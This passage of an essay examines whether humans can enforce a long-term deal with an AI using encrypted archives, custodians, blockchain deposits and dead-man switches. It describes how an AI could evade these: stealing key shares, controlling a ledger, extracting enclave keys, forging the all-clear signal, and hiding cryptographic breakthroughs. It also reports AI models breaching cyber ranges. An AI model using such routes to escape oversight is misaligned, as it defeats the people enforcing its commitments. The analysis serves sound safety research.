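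3. A sufficiently superior AI could gain that control.
4. The mechanism therefore binds the AI only while the AI lacks that control.

If enforcement mechanisms run on machines, and whoever controls the machines decides what happens, then enforcement depends on control of hardware, whether or not a superior AI is involved. The claim about a superior AI adds that the mechanism may stop binding at some point, possibly well before a twenty-year promise ends.

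### Where the archive needs hardware

A mechanism needs machines or people to take an action, such as moving coins, sending a signal or combining shares, but not to keep an encrypted file unreadable. The deal can therefore let the AI keep a copy on its own computers. Once three custodians have destroyed their shares, seizing every building they worked in would not help the AI read the file.

So the archive scheme needs hardware outside the AI's control only to keep at least three of the five shares secret from it for twenty years, and to give at least three custodians time to erase their shares if the AI enters the region. Erasing a share may take only minutes, so the custodians wouldn't have to hold out against a long attack.

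Secrecy is the harder part, because the custodians may not notice when it is lost. A custodian will see a smashed door but may never learn that someone copied a file. If the AI has copied three shares by the twelfth year, the custodians may spend the next eight years guarding a key it already has.

The keeping condition uses c, the chance that a promise-breaker captures the pledge, and assumes the AI doesn't know the outcome in advance. But an AI that can test its stolen shares before it crosses the border can find out whether they rebuild the key. If they do, c is 1, and the threat to the archive no longer restrains the AI. If the AI has a 2% chance each year of obtaining three shares, it has about a one-in-three chance of getting the key before the term ends.

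### Halting, reading and forging

Control of a machine can mean the power to halt it, read its secrets, or forge its outputs, and an attacker may have one of these powers without the others. For example, an attacker who cuts a cable can halt a machine without learning anything from it, while one who copies its disk learns its secrets and may leave it running normally.

An attacker can forge signed messages without reading the signing key. Banks, for example, often keep their signing keys in a device that signs messages on request but never reveals the key. An intruder who breaks into the computer connected to this device can make it sign false messages until the bank locks him out. If he had copied the key, he could keep signing from anywhere, even after being locked out.

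The table shows what an AI that has broken its promise would gain from each power. The monitoring station in the last row sends the dead-man switch its weekly all-clear.

| What the AI controls | Halting | Reading secrets | Forging outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the ledger's computing power | It keeps out the report of a breach and gets its deposit back | It gains nothing, because the ledger is public | It fails, because it can't produce the custodians' signatures |
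| Three custodians' devices | The archive stays locked | It gets the key | It gains little, because false shares don't rebuild the key |
| The monitoring station | The switch erases the key | It can sign the all-clear from anywhere | It keeps the all-clear coming |

The claim that whoever controls the machines decides what happens is therefore too simple, because the kind of control the AI needs depends on the arrangement. With the custodians, it has to read their devices, since halting them gains it nothing by itself. With the deposit, it only has to block messages.

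The deposit is so exposed because its program returns the coins unless it receives a report of a breach. The parties could reverse this rule so that the coins stay locked for good unless three custodians sign a release. An AI that blocked messages would then lose its own deposit. But a rival could also block the release, and an AI that had kept its word would then lose its deposit. The reversed rule therefore lowers c but also lowers a, the chance that a promise-keeper gets the pledge back.

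### What a majority of a ledger can do

Allen and colleagues compare a blockchain to a public bulletin board where people can post messages but not erase them. A blockchain is meant to give everyone the same final record and to eventually accept every valid entry, even if attackers control some of the computers that run it. An attacker who controls a large enough share of the system can defeat both aims.

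In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle by repeated guessing, and the winner adds the next block of entries to the record. If two versions of the record conflict, the network follows the one that took more computing work to produce. An attacker can therefore erase the latest public blocks by building a rival version in secret and publishing it once it has taken more work than the public one.

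Suppose the ledger contains the custodians' report of a breach, and the AI's rival version, which leaves the report out, is z blocks behind. Let h be the AI's share of all the computing power in the race, so that each new block has a chance h of being the AI's. Let Q(z) be the chance that the AI ever draws level. After the next block it is either z − 1 or z + 1 blocks behind, so

Q(z) = h × Q(z − 1) + (1 − h) × Q(z + 1), with Q(0) = 1.

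If h is below one half, the solution is

**Q(z) = (h / (1 − h))^z**

If h is one half or more, the AI draws level with certainty, and with more than half it goes on to overtake. The chance of success rises steeply as its share approaches that point:

| AI's share of computing power | Chance of making up six blocks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

These figures assume that the AI starts six blocks behind. If it had been mining in secret while the public record added those six blocks, it would probably start closer. A calculation that includes this head start gives an AI with a 30% share about a 16% chance of success, so the simple formula understates the risk.

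Even an AI that is certain to catch up may take a long time to do it. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes. With 60% of the computing power, an AI would need about five hours on average to catch up from six blocks behind, and about five years to catch up from a year behind. Old entries are therefore much safer than new ones, even against an AI with most of the computing power.

An AI with huge data centres would not automatically have such a share, because Bitcoin miners use chips built for this one puzzle. It would have to make or buy millions of them, or take over existing ones. But most miners combine their efforts in pools, and a pool's operator usually chooses which entries go into its blocks, so an AI might be able to influence a few operators instead of acquiring the chips.

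Other ledgers, including Ethereum since 2022, give people votes in proportion to the coins they deposit, called their stake. In the usual design, an entry becomes final when the holders of two thirds of the stake have approved it. Anyone with more than one third can stop entries from becoming final by refusing to vote, and anyone with two thirds can decide alone which valid entries become final.

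For two conflicting records to both become final, each needs votes from two thirds of the stake. That makes four thirds in total, so at least one third of the stake must have voted for both. The ledger can then destroy the double voters' deposits. These deposits are a pledge, and like other pledges they do little to deter an AI that votes with stolen keys, because it loses other people's coins, or an AI that no longer needs coins.

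Even with 99% of the computing power or stake, the AI could not spend someone else's coins or forge the custodians' report. A transfer needs a signature made with the owner's secret key, and every computer that checks the ledger rejects a block containing an unsigned transfer, however much work or stake supports it.

The AI could keep the custodians' report off the ledger, though, and that would be enough to avoid losing the deposit. If it waited until the last month of the term to enter the region, it would have to control the ledger for only a month.

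### The DAO

The people who run a ledger can change its rules to move coins without the owner's signature. The people who run Ethereum did this in 2016 after a theft from the DAO, an investment fund that existed only as a smart contract.

Because of an error, the contract paid out each withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. An attacker exploited this with a program that requested another withdrawal each time a payment arrived, and drained about $50 million. The contract's rules stopped the attacker from spending the coins for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response.

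Some people held that the attacker had only done what the code allowed. Most of Ethereum's operators disagreed and installed new software that moved the coins to another contract, from which investors could get their money back. This is called a hard fork, because the record splits in two when some people refuse the change. Those who refused kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the coins.

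The operators agreed on different rules, without anyone stealing the attacker's key or breaking a signature. Most of the value went with the record that most people chose to use. So the guarantee that only owners can move their coins depends on enough people continuing to run software that enforces it.

If an AI that had made a deal exploited an error to withdraw its deposit early, people could reverse the withdrawal, provided they noticed in time and agreed to do so. But the AI also has to consider that people might vote to take its deposit even though it had kept its word, and that possibility lowers a.

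An AI with enough influence over people could use the same procedure. If it forfeited its coins by entering the region, the operators could adopt new rules that returned them. Destroying the key to the archive is more final, because no vote can restore the archive once too few shares remain.

### Chips that vouch for their software

One response to the concern that somebody has to control the machine is to build machines that limit their owners' control. Many processors now contain a protected area, often called a secure enclave, that hides a program's data from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Phones use such areas to protect the face or fingerprint data that unlocks them.

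A secure chip can also provide attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip computes the program's hash, which changes if the program does.
3. The chip signs the hash with its secret key.
4. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program she expects.

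This would be convenient for the archive because a chip in the AI's own data centre could hold the key and run a program that releases it only after twenty years and with three custodians' approval. People could check the attestation from anywhere, and nobody would have to guard the building.

The arrangement depends on the AI that owns the chip being unable to extract the chip's secrets, and research published in 2025 and 2026 gives strong reason to doubt that today's chips can prevent this. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. From the recordings they extracted secret keys that the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors were supposed to hide. They built the equipment for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand parts, and presented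 the work again in 2026.

The attack, called TEE.fail, took about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It also requires control of the operating system, which an attacker who owns the computer already has. The Hacker News (2025) adds that some of the stolen attestation keys came from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With those keys, the researchers could run AI programs without protection while appearing to run them on Nvidia's protected hardware. Two other attacks from the same autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on an older type of memory.

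An AI with a stolen attestation key could sign a statement that the agreed program was running on a sealed chip while it ran something else. People checking the signature would find it valid. The AI could forge any number of these statements with the same key.

The manufacturers had not promised protection against these attacks. Allen and colleagues explain that the chips' designers aimed to stop hostile software, not someone with a probe. Intel's original version protected memory more strongly, but Intel gave up some of that protection in later server designs so that they could handle terabytes of data efficiently. The later encryption turns identical data into identical scrambled text, which helps anyone watching the memory, and Intel documents this compromise. The survey warns that people are tempted to rely on secure chips more than the design justifies, because attacking one still takes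 some skill.

Attackers do not always need physical access either. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let them extract secrets and forge attestations with software alone, because certain processors failed to clear some internal data. A manufacturer could also certify a chip that isn't secure. Allen and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency, and point out that nothing in the procedure would prevent it. An AI that designed or made the chips would have a similar opportunity.

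Cloud companies deal with the physical risk by keeping the chips in guarded buildings, and some recent research ties each attestation to evidence that the machine is in a registered data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealed enclosures that would erase their keys if anyone tampered with them, but reports that several technical problems remain. Until such enclosures exist, attestation is useful mainly when someone other than the adversary has the chip. A custodian who kept her share in a secure chip in her own safe would be better protected against an AI that could reach her only through the network.

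### Simulated break-ins

Another part of the argument is that a sufficiently superior AI could gain control of the machines. This is hard to dispute as a claim about some possible AI, since "sufficiently" can mean any amount of ability. It is more useful to ask how close existing systems are to gaining control and what still prevents them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had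 completed before, in 3 of 10. Both ranges represented small, undefended networks that an attacker had already entered.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had gained administrative control of the range's research systems without human help. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

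According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI's hardened cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for or responding to intruders. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' main defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords.

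The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that most organisations accumulate. Some of these differences made it harder to attack than a typical company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since more money, better tools or human guidance could improve them.

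A little evidence comes from outside the ranges. AISI spent two weeks using various models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and the models helped its staff find several real ones. The staff directed the search and wanted it to succeed, so this is better evidence of the models' ability to find weaknesses than of what they could do against opposition.

A range is a single company network with one administrator to impersonate, whereas the AI would need shares from three custodians, who might be in different countries and use different equipment. One of them might keep her share on paper in a safe, where no hacker could reach it. A large ledger is spread even more widely. The AISI results do not show a model taking over thousands of separately owned machines, let alone a power grid or a chip factory, and keeping control while people try to take it back.

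But money would not be much of an obstacle. If each custodian's network were as easy to enter as Zero Energy, attacking all five would cost less than $1,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The AI would have twenty years to try. Results on the ranges show how quickly attackers can improve, since Mythos Preview's first success against a weakly defended network came less than eight months before the Astra models' success against a hardened one.

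An AI might not need to break in. People already give AI systems access to company networks because the systems are useful there, and over two decades they may let these systems run data centres, power stations and chip factories for the same reason. In the region deal, the humans begin by dropping their opposition to the AI's projects elsewhere. If those projects include the factories that make the custodians' equipment, the humans have traded away some of the control they need to enforce the AI's promise.

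### Ignoring a ledger that works

All these attacks could fail, leaving the ledger accurate, the custodians loyal, and the chips unopened. The AI may still break its promise without losing anything it cares about if it can take or rebuild whatever the pledge was supposed to give it.

A deposit of coins no longer restrains an AI that can seize what it would have bought with them. The contract destroys the coins exactly as the code requires, but this does not stop the AI. Similarly, soldiers can occupy a house after an invasion even if the land registry is still correct and the owner could prove her title in court.

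Better code, more miners and stronger chips don't help against this, because the enforcement mechanism worked as designed. The parties assumed that the AI would still have to buy things, and that assumption no longer holds.

The archive is less exposed, but its value to the AI, V, falls if an AI with machines everywhere can rebuild much of the archive from old satellite pictures, traces in the ground and witnesses' memories. The same growth in physical ability could also help the AI reach the custodians, which would raise c.

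Two changes can together lead the AI to break its promise even if neither would alone. Suppose a is 0.95, c is 0.05, V is 100, and G, the gain from breach, is 60. If only c changes, rising to 0.2, the left side of the keeping condition is 0.75 × 100 = 75, which is above 60, so the promise holds. If only V changes, falling to 75, the left side is 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, and the promise still holds. If both change, the left side is 0.75 × 75, or about 56, which is below 60, so the AI does better by taking the region.

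The archive is most likely to survive this if its contents exist nowhere else. If the AI can't rebuild them or get three shares, it has to decrypt the file without the key.

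## The argument that a more capable AI could break the mathematics

To decrypt the archive without the key, the AI has to break the cipher. It can work on its own copy of the file, in its own data centre, for twenty years, and nobody else will know how far it has got. Guards and loyal custodians can't prevent this.

Nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use is hard to break. Cryptographers trust the leading ciphers because capable people have attacked them for decades and failed. Their failure is weaker evidence that an AI with more mathematical insight than any of them would also fail, because it might find a quick method they missed.

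But a more capable AI can't find a quick method for solving a problem if none exists. It can only discover sooner than people do that a problem they believed to be hard can be solved quickly.

### Computational security

A cipher has computational security if an attacker with limited computing power has almost no chance of learning anything from the encrypted file. In practice, cryptographers set numbers for both the computing power and the chance. They might require, for example, that an attacker who performs 2^100 steps has at most a 2^−28 chance of success. An attacker who simply guesses a 128-bit key has exactly that chance, because 2^100 guesses cover 2^−28 of the 2^128 possible keys.

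Theorists prefer a definition based on what happens as the key gets longer. A cipher with a key of length n is secure if, for every attacker whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the chance of success eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. This definition makes proofs easier, but it guarantees nothing about a particular key length, such as 256 bits.

Both definitions depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A function f is one-way if a computer can quickly compute f(x) from x, but every fast algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from their product with an ordinary computer. Theorists have proved that a cipher can protect a long file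 with a short key only if one-way functions exist, and that any one-way function can be used to build such a cipher.

### Why nobody has a proof

A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most experts believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

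Suppose they are wrong and P equals NP. The AI has the encrypted archive and the hash that the humans published on the first day. It could then proceed as follows:

1. It asks whether any key beginning with 0 turns the encrypted file into a file with the published hash. A computer can check a proposed key by decrypting the file and hashing the result, so this question is in NP.
2. Since P equals NP, a computer can answer the question quickly, which gives the AI the first digit of the key.
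3. It fixes that digit and asks the same question about the next one.

If P equaled NP, an attacker could efficiently recover a cipher's key by answering one yes-or-no question per bit, or 256 questions for a 256-bit key. Any proof that ciphers of this kind stay hard to break as their keys grow would therefore also prove that P differs from NP.

Even that proof would not be enough, because P and NP concern the hardest cases of a problem, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every random key. For example, SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, is one of the hardest problems in NP. But the computer scientist Ryan Williams says in an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve it all the time in practice and struggle only with the worst cases.

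### Five possible worlds

In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described and named five possible worlds, all consistent with what mathematicians could prove. They differ in which problems are actually hard, and therefore in how much of the archive deal would survive.

| World | What is true there | What happens to the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly enough | The AI can read the archive |
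| Heuristica | NP has hard cases, but they are so rare that nobody can reliably produce them | The AI can read the archive, because a random key is an ordinary case |
| Pessiland | People can produce hard problems, but not together with their solutions, so one-way functions don't exist | The AI can read the archive |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | The cipher and the custodians' signatures can work, but strangers can't send each other secrets over an open line |
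| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible too | Every part can work, if people have chosen sound schemes |

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the recipient can decrypt it, using a secret key. Browsers use this kind of cryptography to agree on a secret key with a website they have never contacted. One-way functions are enough for symmetric encryption, in which both sides already have the same key, and for digital signatures, even though signatures use public keys.

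The archive needs only symmetric encryption, so it could remain secure in Minicrypt. The weak point would be the first day, when the humans distribute the five shares. If they send the shares over the internet under public-key encryption, the AI can record the traffic and decrypt it when it finds a method, perhaps twelve years later. It would then have all five shares without approaching any custodian. Carrying the shares by hand removes this risk and costs very little.

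Nobody has found a way to turn an arbitrary one-way function into a hash function for which no one can find two files with the same hash. But this property mainly protects the AI, which wants to be sure the humans return the right file, so it has to hold against the humans, who are the weaker mathematicians.

We don't know which of these worlds we live in. Living in Cryptomania wouldn't protect people who had chosen a weak scheme either.

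### Guessing and insight

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. At 10^18 guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. To finish within the twenty years of the deal, the AI would need to guess more than 500 billion times as fast.

Even an AI with the resources of a solar system could not feasibly guess a 256-bit key. An ordinary computer must use at least a certain amount of energy for each bit it erases. At room temperature, just counting through 2^256 keys would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10^22 years. Machines that avoid erasing information could in principle use less, and a large quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of guesses, but that is still 2^128, which is too many.

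A better algorithm removes the need to guess. RSA, a public-key system from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two secret primes. If trying possible factors one by one were the best method, a 512-bit product would be safe, because the search could take about 2^256 divisions. A method called the number field sieve is so much faster that researchers used it to factor a 512-bit RSA number in 1999. This is why RSA keys now have thousands of bits.

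Two results from 2026 illustrate the difference. In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes this to coordinated computing capacity, not a new algorithm. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys in the old 1,024-bit version of RSA, according to Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

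People can plan for growth in computing power because they can count chips and power stations and add a margin. They have no comparable way to predict mathematical insight. A new method may reduce the computation an attack needs by a small factor, halve the effective length of the key, or make every key of practical length useless.

### HAWK and a shortened AES

Anthropic published two attacks in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed. One is against HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate in a competition for signatures that would resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the competition, and experts had reviewed HAWK for two years over two rounds of it.

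Several copies of the model worked together in a closed environment with mathematical software and access to published research. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this area, and mostly advised on project management. The model read the literature and eventually found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical object that HAWK uses. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but not whether an attacker could find one. One copy dismissed the idea too early, but another worked out how to use it.

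Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. But HAWK-256 is a small version meant for researchers to attack. The Hacker News (2026) lists the proposed sizes as HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, which are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key length would restore the original security but would remove much of HAWK's efficiency advantage.

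Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, finds it particularly worrying that this attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. So if a deal with an AI relies on a scheme that experts have examined for only a few years, an adversary may be able to break it with patience and $100,000, without superhuman insight.

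The other attack is on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher and an obvious choice for the archive. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and its 128-bit version has ten. Researchers often study shortened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800.

Attacks of this kind use memory to save time. The attacker computes a large table in advance and later looks up fingerprints of the encrypted data in it. Earlier versions had to look up each of 256 possibilities at one stage. The model devised a fingerprint that stays the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further shortcuts made up for part of the extra time.

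Seven-round AES is still safe in practice. Green puts the remaining work at 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first get someone to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under the secret key. The AI attacking the archive has only one encrypted file and can't ask anybody to encrypt another under the same key. Even a petabyte file would contain only about 2^46 of the blocks that AES works on.

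Checking the AES attack was harder than finding it. The model found it in about a week, at a cost of roughly $100,000, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. During a long deal, if the AI's mathematics advances far beyond what people can verify, they may not know whether to believe a claim that their cipher is weak.

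Anthropic also describes preliminary work on other ciphers. The largest improvement was on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The model's attack on that version needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour, but the full 24-round cipher remains unbroken.

### Schemes that few people had attacked

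Anthropic and partners at three universities also built CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well AI models can break cryptographic schemes. It draws on four NIST competitions and has 191 tasks: 49 schemes with known practical attacks, 135 with none found in public review, and 7 challenges at the strength real systems use. A model might solve the first 49 by remembering a published paper, so success on the other 142 is better evidence that it can find attacks itself.

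In November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax announced that an unreleased model had broken several of the 135. For Waterfall and Blender, two hash functions submitted to NIST's contest for a new standard, the model found pairs of files with the same hash in less than three seconds on a single processor core. In about six seconds, it also recovered a working secret key for one version of ROLLO-I, an encryption scheme that had reached the second round of NIST's search for quantum-resistant cryptography.

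These results come from the company, which has an interest in impressing people. They also mix flaws in the mathematics with errors in the programs that implement it. For a signature scheme called DRS, for example, the model exploited a programmer's typo, one "&" instead of two. Such an error is not evidence about the underlying mathematical problem, though an AI could still use it.

None of these schemes became a standard, and cryptographers have spent far less effort on them than on AES. The breaks therefore don't show whether AI models can break only weak schemes that nobody had looked at closely, or will go on to break stronger ones. Anthropic reports that within one year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed, and it warns against assuming that they will stop improving.

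### A hardness assumption under review

In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about hard problems. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each clause of the formula has three terms. According to the hypothesis, for some constant d greater than zero, the worst cases with n variables take at least 2^(dn) steps. The model's algorithm is supposed to take fewer steps than this for every d greater than zero, once n is large enough.

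Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, and Williams agreed to organise an independent review, but warned that nobody should treat their involvement as certification. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean proof confirms a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

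Even if the proof is correct, the algorithm still takes longer than any fixed power of n, so the result doesn't show that P equals NP. It doesn't break AES either. But a correct proof would mean that a belief about hardness that had been standard for about 25 years was false. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes Paturi as surprised and Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, as vindicated. Their reactions are a reason to be cautious about relying on a consensus that a problem is hard.

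### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem hard even for quantum computers. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA and the elliptic-curve systems that secure most internet traffic and cryptocurrencies. NIST has therefore adopted two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

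Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them faster and more compact. Cryptographers had generally assumed that this regularity doesn't help an attacker. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks don't use it. An unreleased version of Claude, however, found a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity.

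For a lattice with a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the new algorithm takes about n^(C log n) steps for some constant C, ignoring some smaller factors. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^(n/2).

An algorithm whose running time grows slowly can still be useless at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²).

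| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The new attack is better only in the bottom two rows, where neither attack is practical. The real situation is similar. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components, which makes the new algorithm even slower. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. The group, a panel of independent cryptographers, calls the required number of operations "galactic".

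The group also reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, so the research raised confidence in them while lowering it in structured ones. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the findings "a limited signal" that structured lattices may have further weaknesses.

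These conclusions are provisional. In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that no independent mathematician had yet checked the proofs. Lean had verified them against formal statements of the results, but only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. The review group expects people to improve the attack soon, but regards it as an open question whether improvements will make the actual standards easier to break.

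### A warning without details

Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

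The agencies didn't explain what the companies had found. According to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* in the Hindustan Times, a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a discovery other than those in Anthropic's papers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, from the newsletter thezvi, attributes the undisclosed findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also notes that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The findings may be minor, but outsiders can't tell.

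For a deal with an AI, the secrecy matters more than the details. The companies told the government about the weakness because they wanted it fixed, but an AI that wanted the archive would have every reason to keep a similar discovery secret.

The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, which CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". The AI could do the same under the archive deal, which lets it keep a copy of the encrypted file from the first day.

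### Which tools look safest

Green sees a large difference between symmetric and public-key cryptography. Designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately build messy structures that are quick to apply and hard to untangle, and he doubts that more hours of AI work alone will change this. An AI would probably need entirely new techniques, which he hadn't yet seen from any model. AI may also help people design stronger ciphers.

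Public-key encryption needs a more delicate mathematical object, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called a trapdoor. People have found only a handful of problems that provide one, and Green thinks too few researchers have worked on them, even on RSA, to rule out better attacks. He still thinks this is a good time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is choosing new standards anyway.

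Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, is more worried about timing. The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026) reports that in October 2026, weeks before the lattice papers, he saw a "good chance" that the practical security of lattices would seriously weaken within two years. He argues from the history of factoring. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* quotes him as saying that if AI brings fifty years of mathematical progress in two, that progress may well include an improvement as large as the step from naive factoring to the number field sieve.

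This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish that such a method exists. The November papers support Buterin only in part, because they revealed a theoretical weakness in structured lattices but didn't reduce the computation needed to attack the versions in use.

Buterin prefers to build on hash functions where possible, because they have little mathematical structure to exploit. A simple hash-based signature works as follows:

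1. A custodian picks two random secrets for each bit of the message she will sign, one for "0" and one for "1". She publishes the hashes of all the secrets.
2. To sign, she reveals one secret for each bit, according to whether the bit is 0 or 1.
3. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare the results with the published hashes.
4. To sign a different message, a forger would need a secret that she hasn't revealed, which means reversing the hash function.

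She can use each set of secrets only once, because a second signature would reveal more of them. But she can prepare many sets in advance, combine their hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until a single hash stands for all of them. The weekly all-clear for the dead-man switch takes 1,040 signatures over twenty years, so 2,048 sets would be plenty. Each signature would be roughly 16 kilobytes, which is inconvenient for a busy website but doesn't matter for a message sent once a week.

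Hash functions alone probably can't replace public-key encryption. Buterin points to long-standing results against building public-key encryption from hash functions. These results only rule out constructions that treat the hash function as a black box, but nearly every known method does. The archive doesn't need public-key encryption if people deliver the shares by hand.

A deposit on a ledger is more exposed. Ethereum and Bitcoin mostly use elliptic-curve signatures, and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation has warned that AI might help break these before quantum computers do. In the deposit scheme, the custodians' public keys stay in a published program for twenty years. If releasing the coins requires signatures from three custodians, an AI that can work out secret keys from public ones can forge all three. Publishing only hashes of the public keys until somebody needs to use the keys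 would hide them for most of that time.

### Replacing the cryptography during a deal

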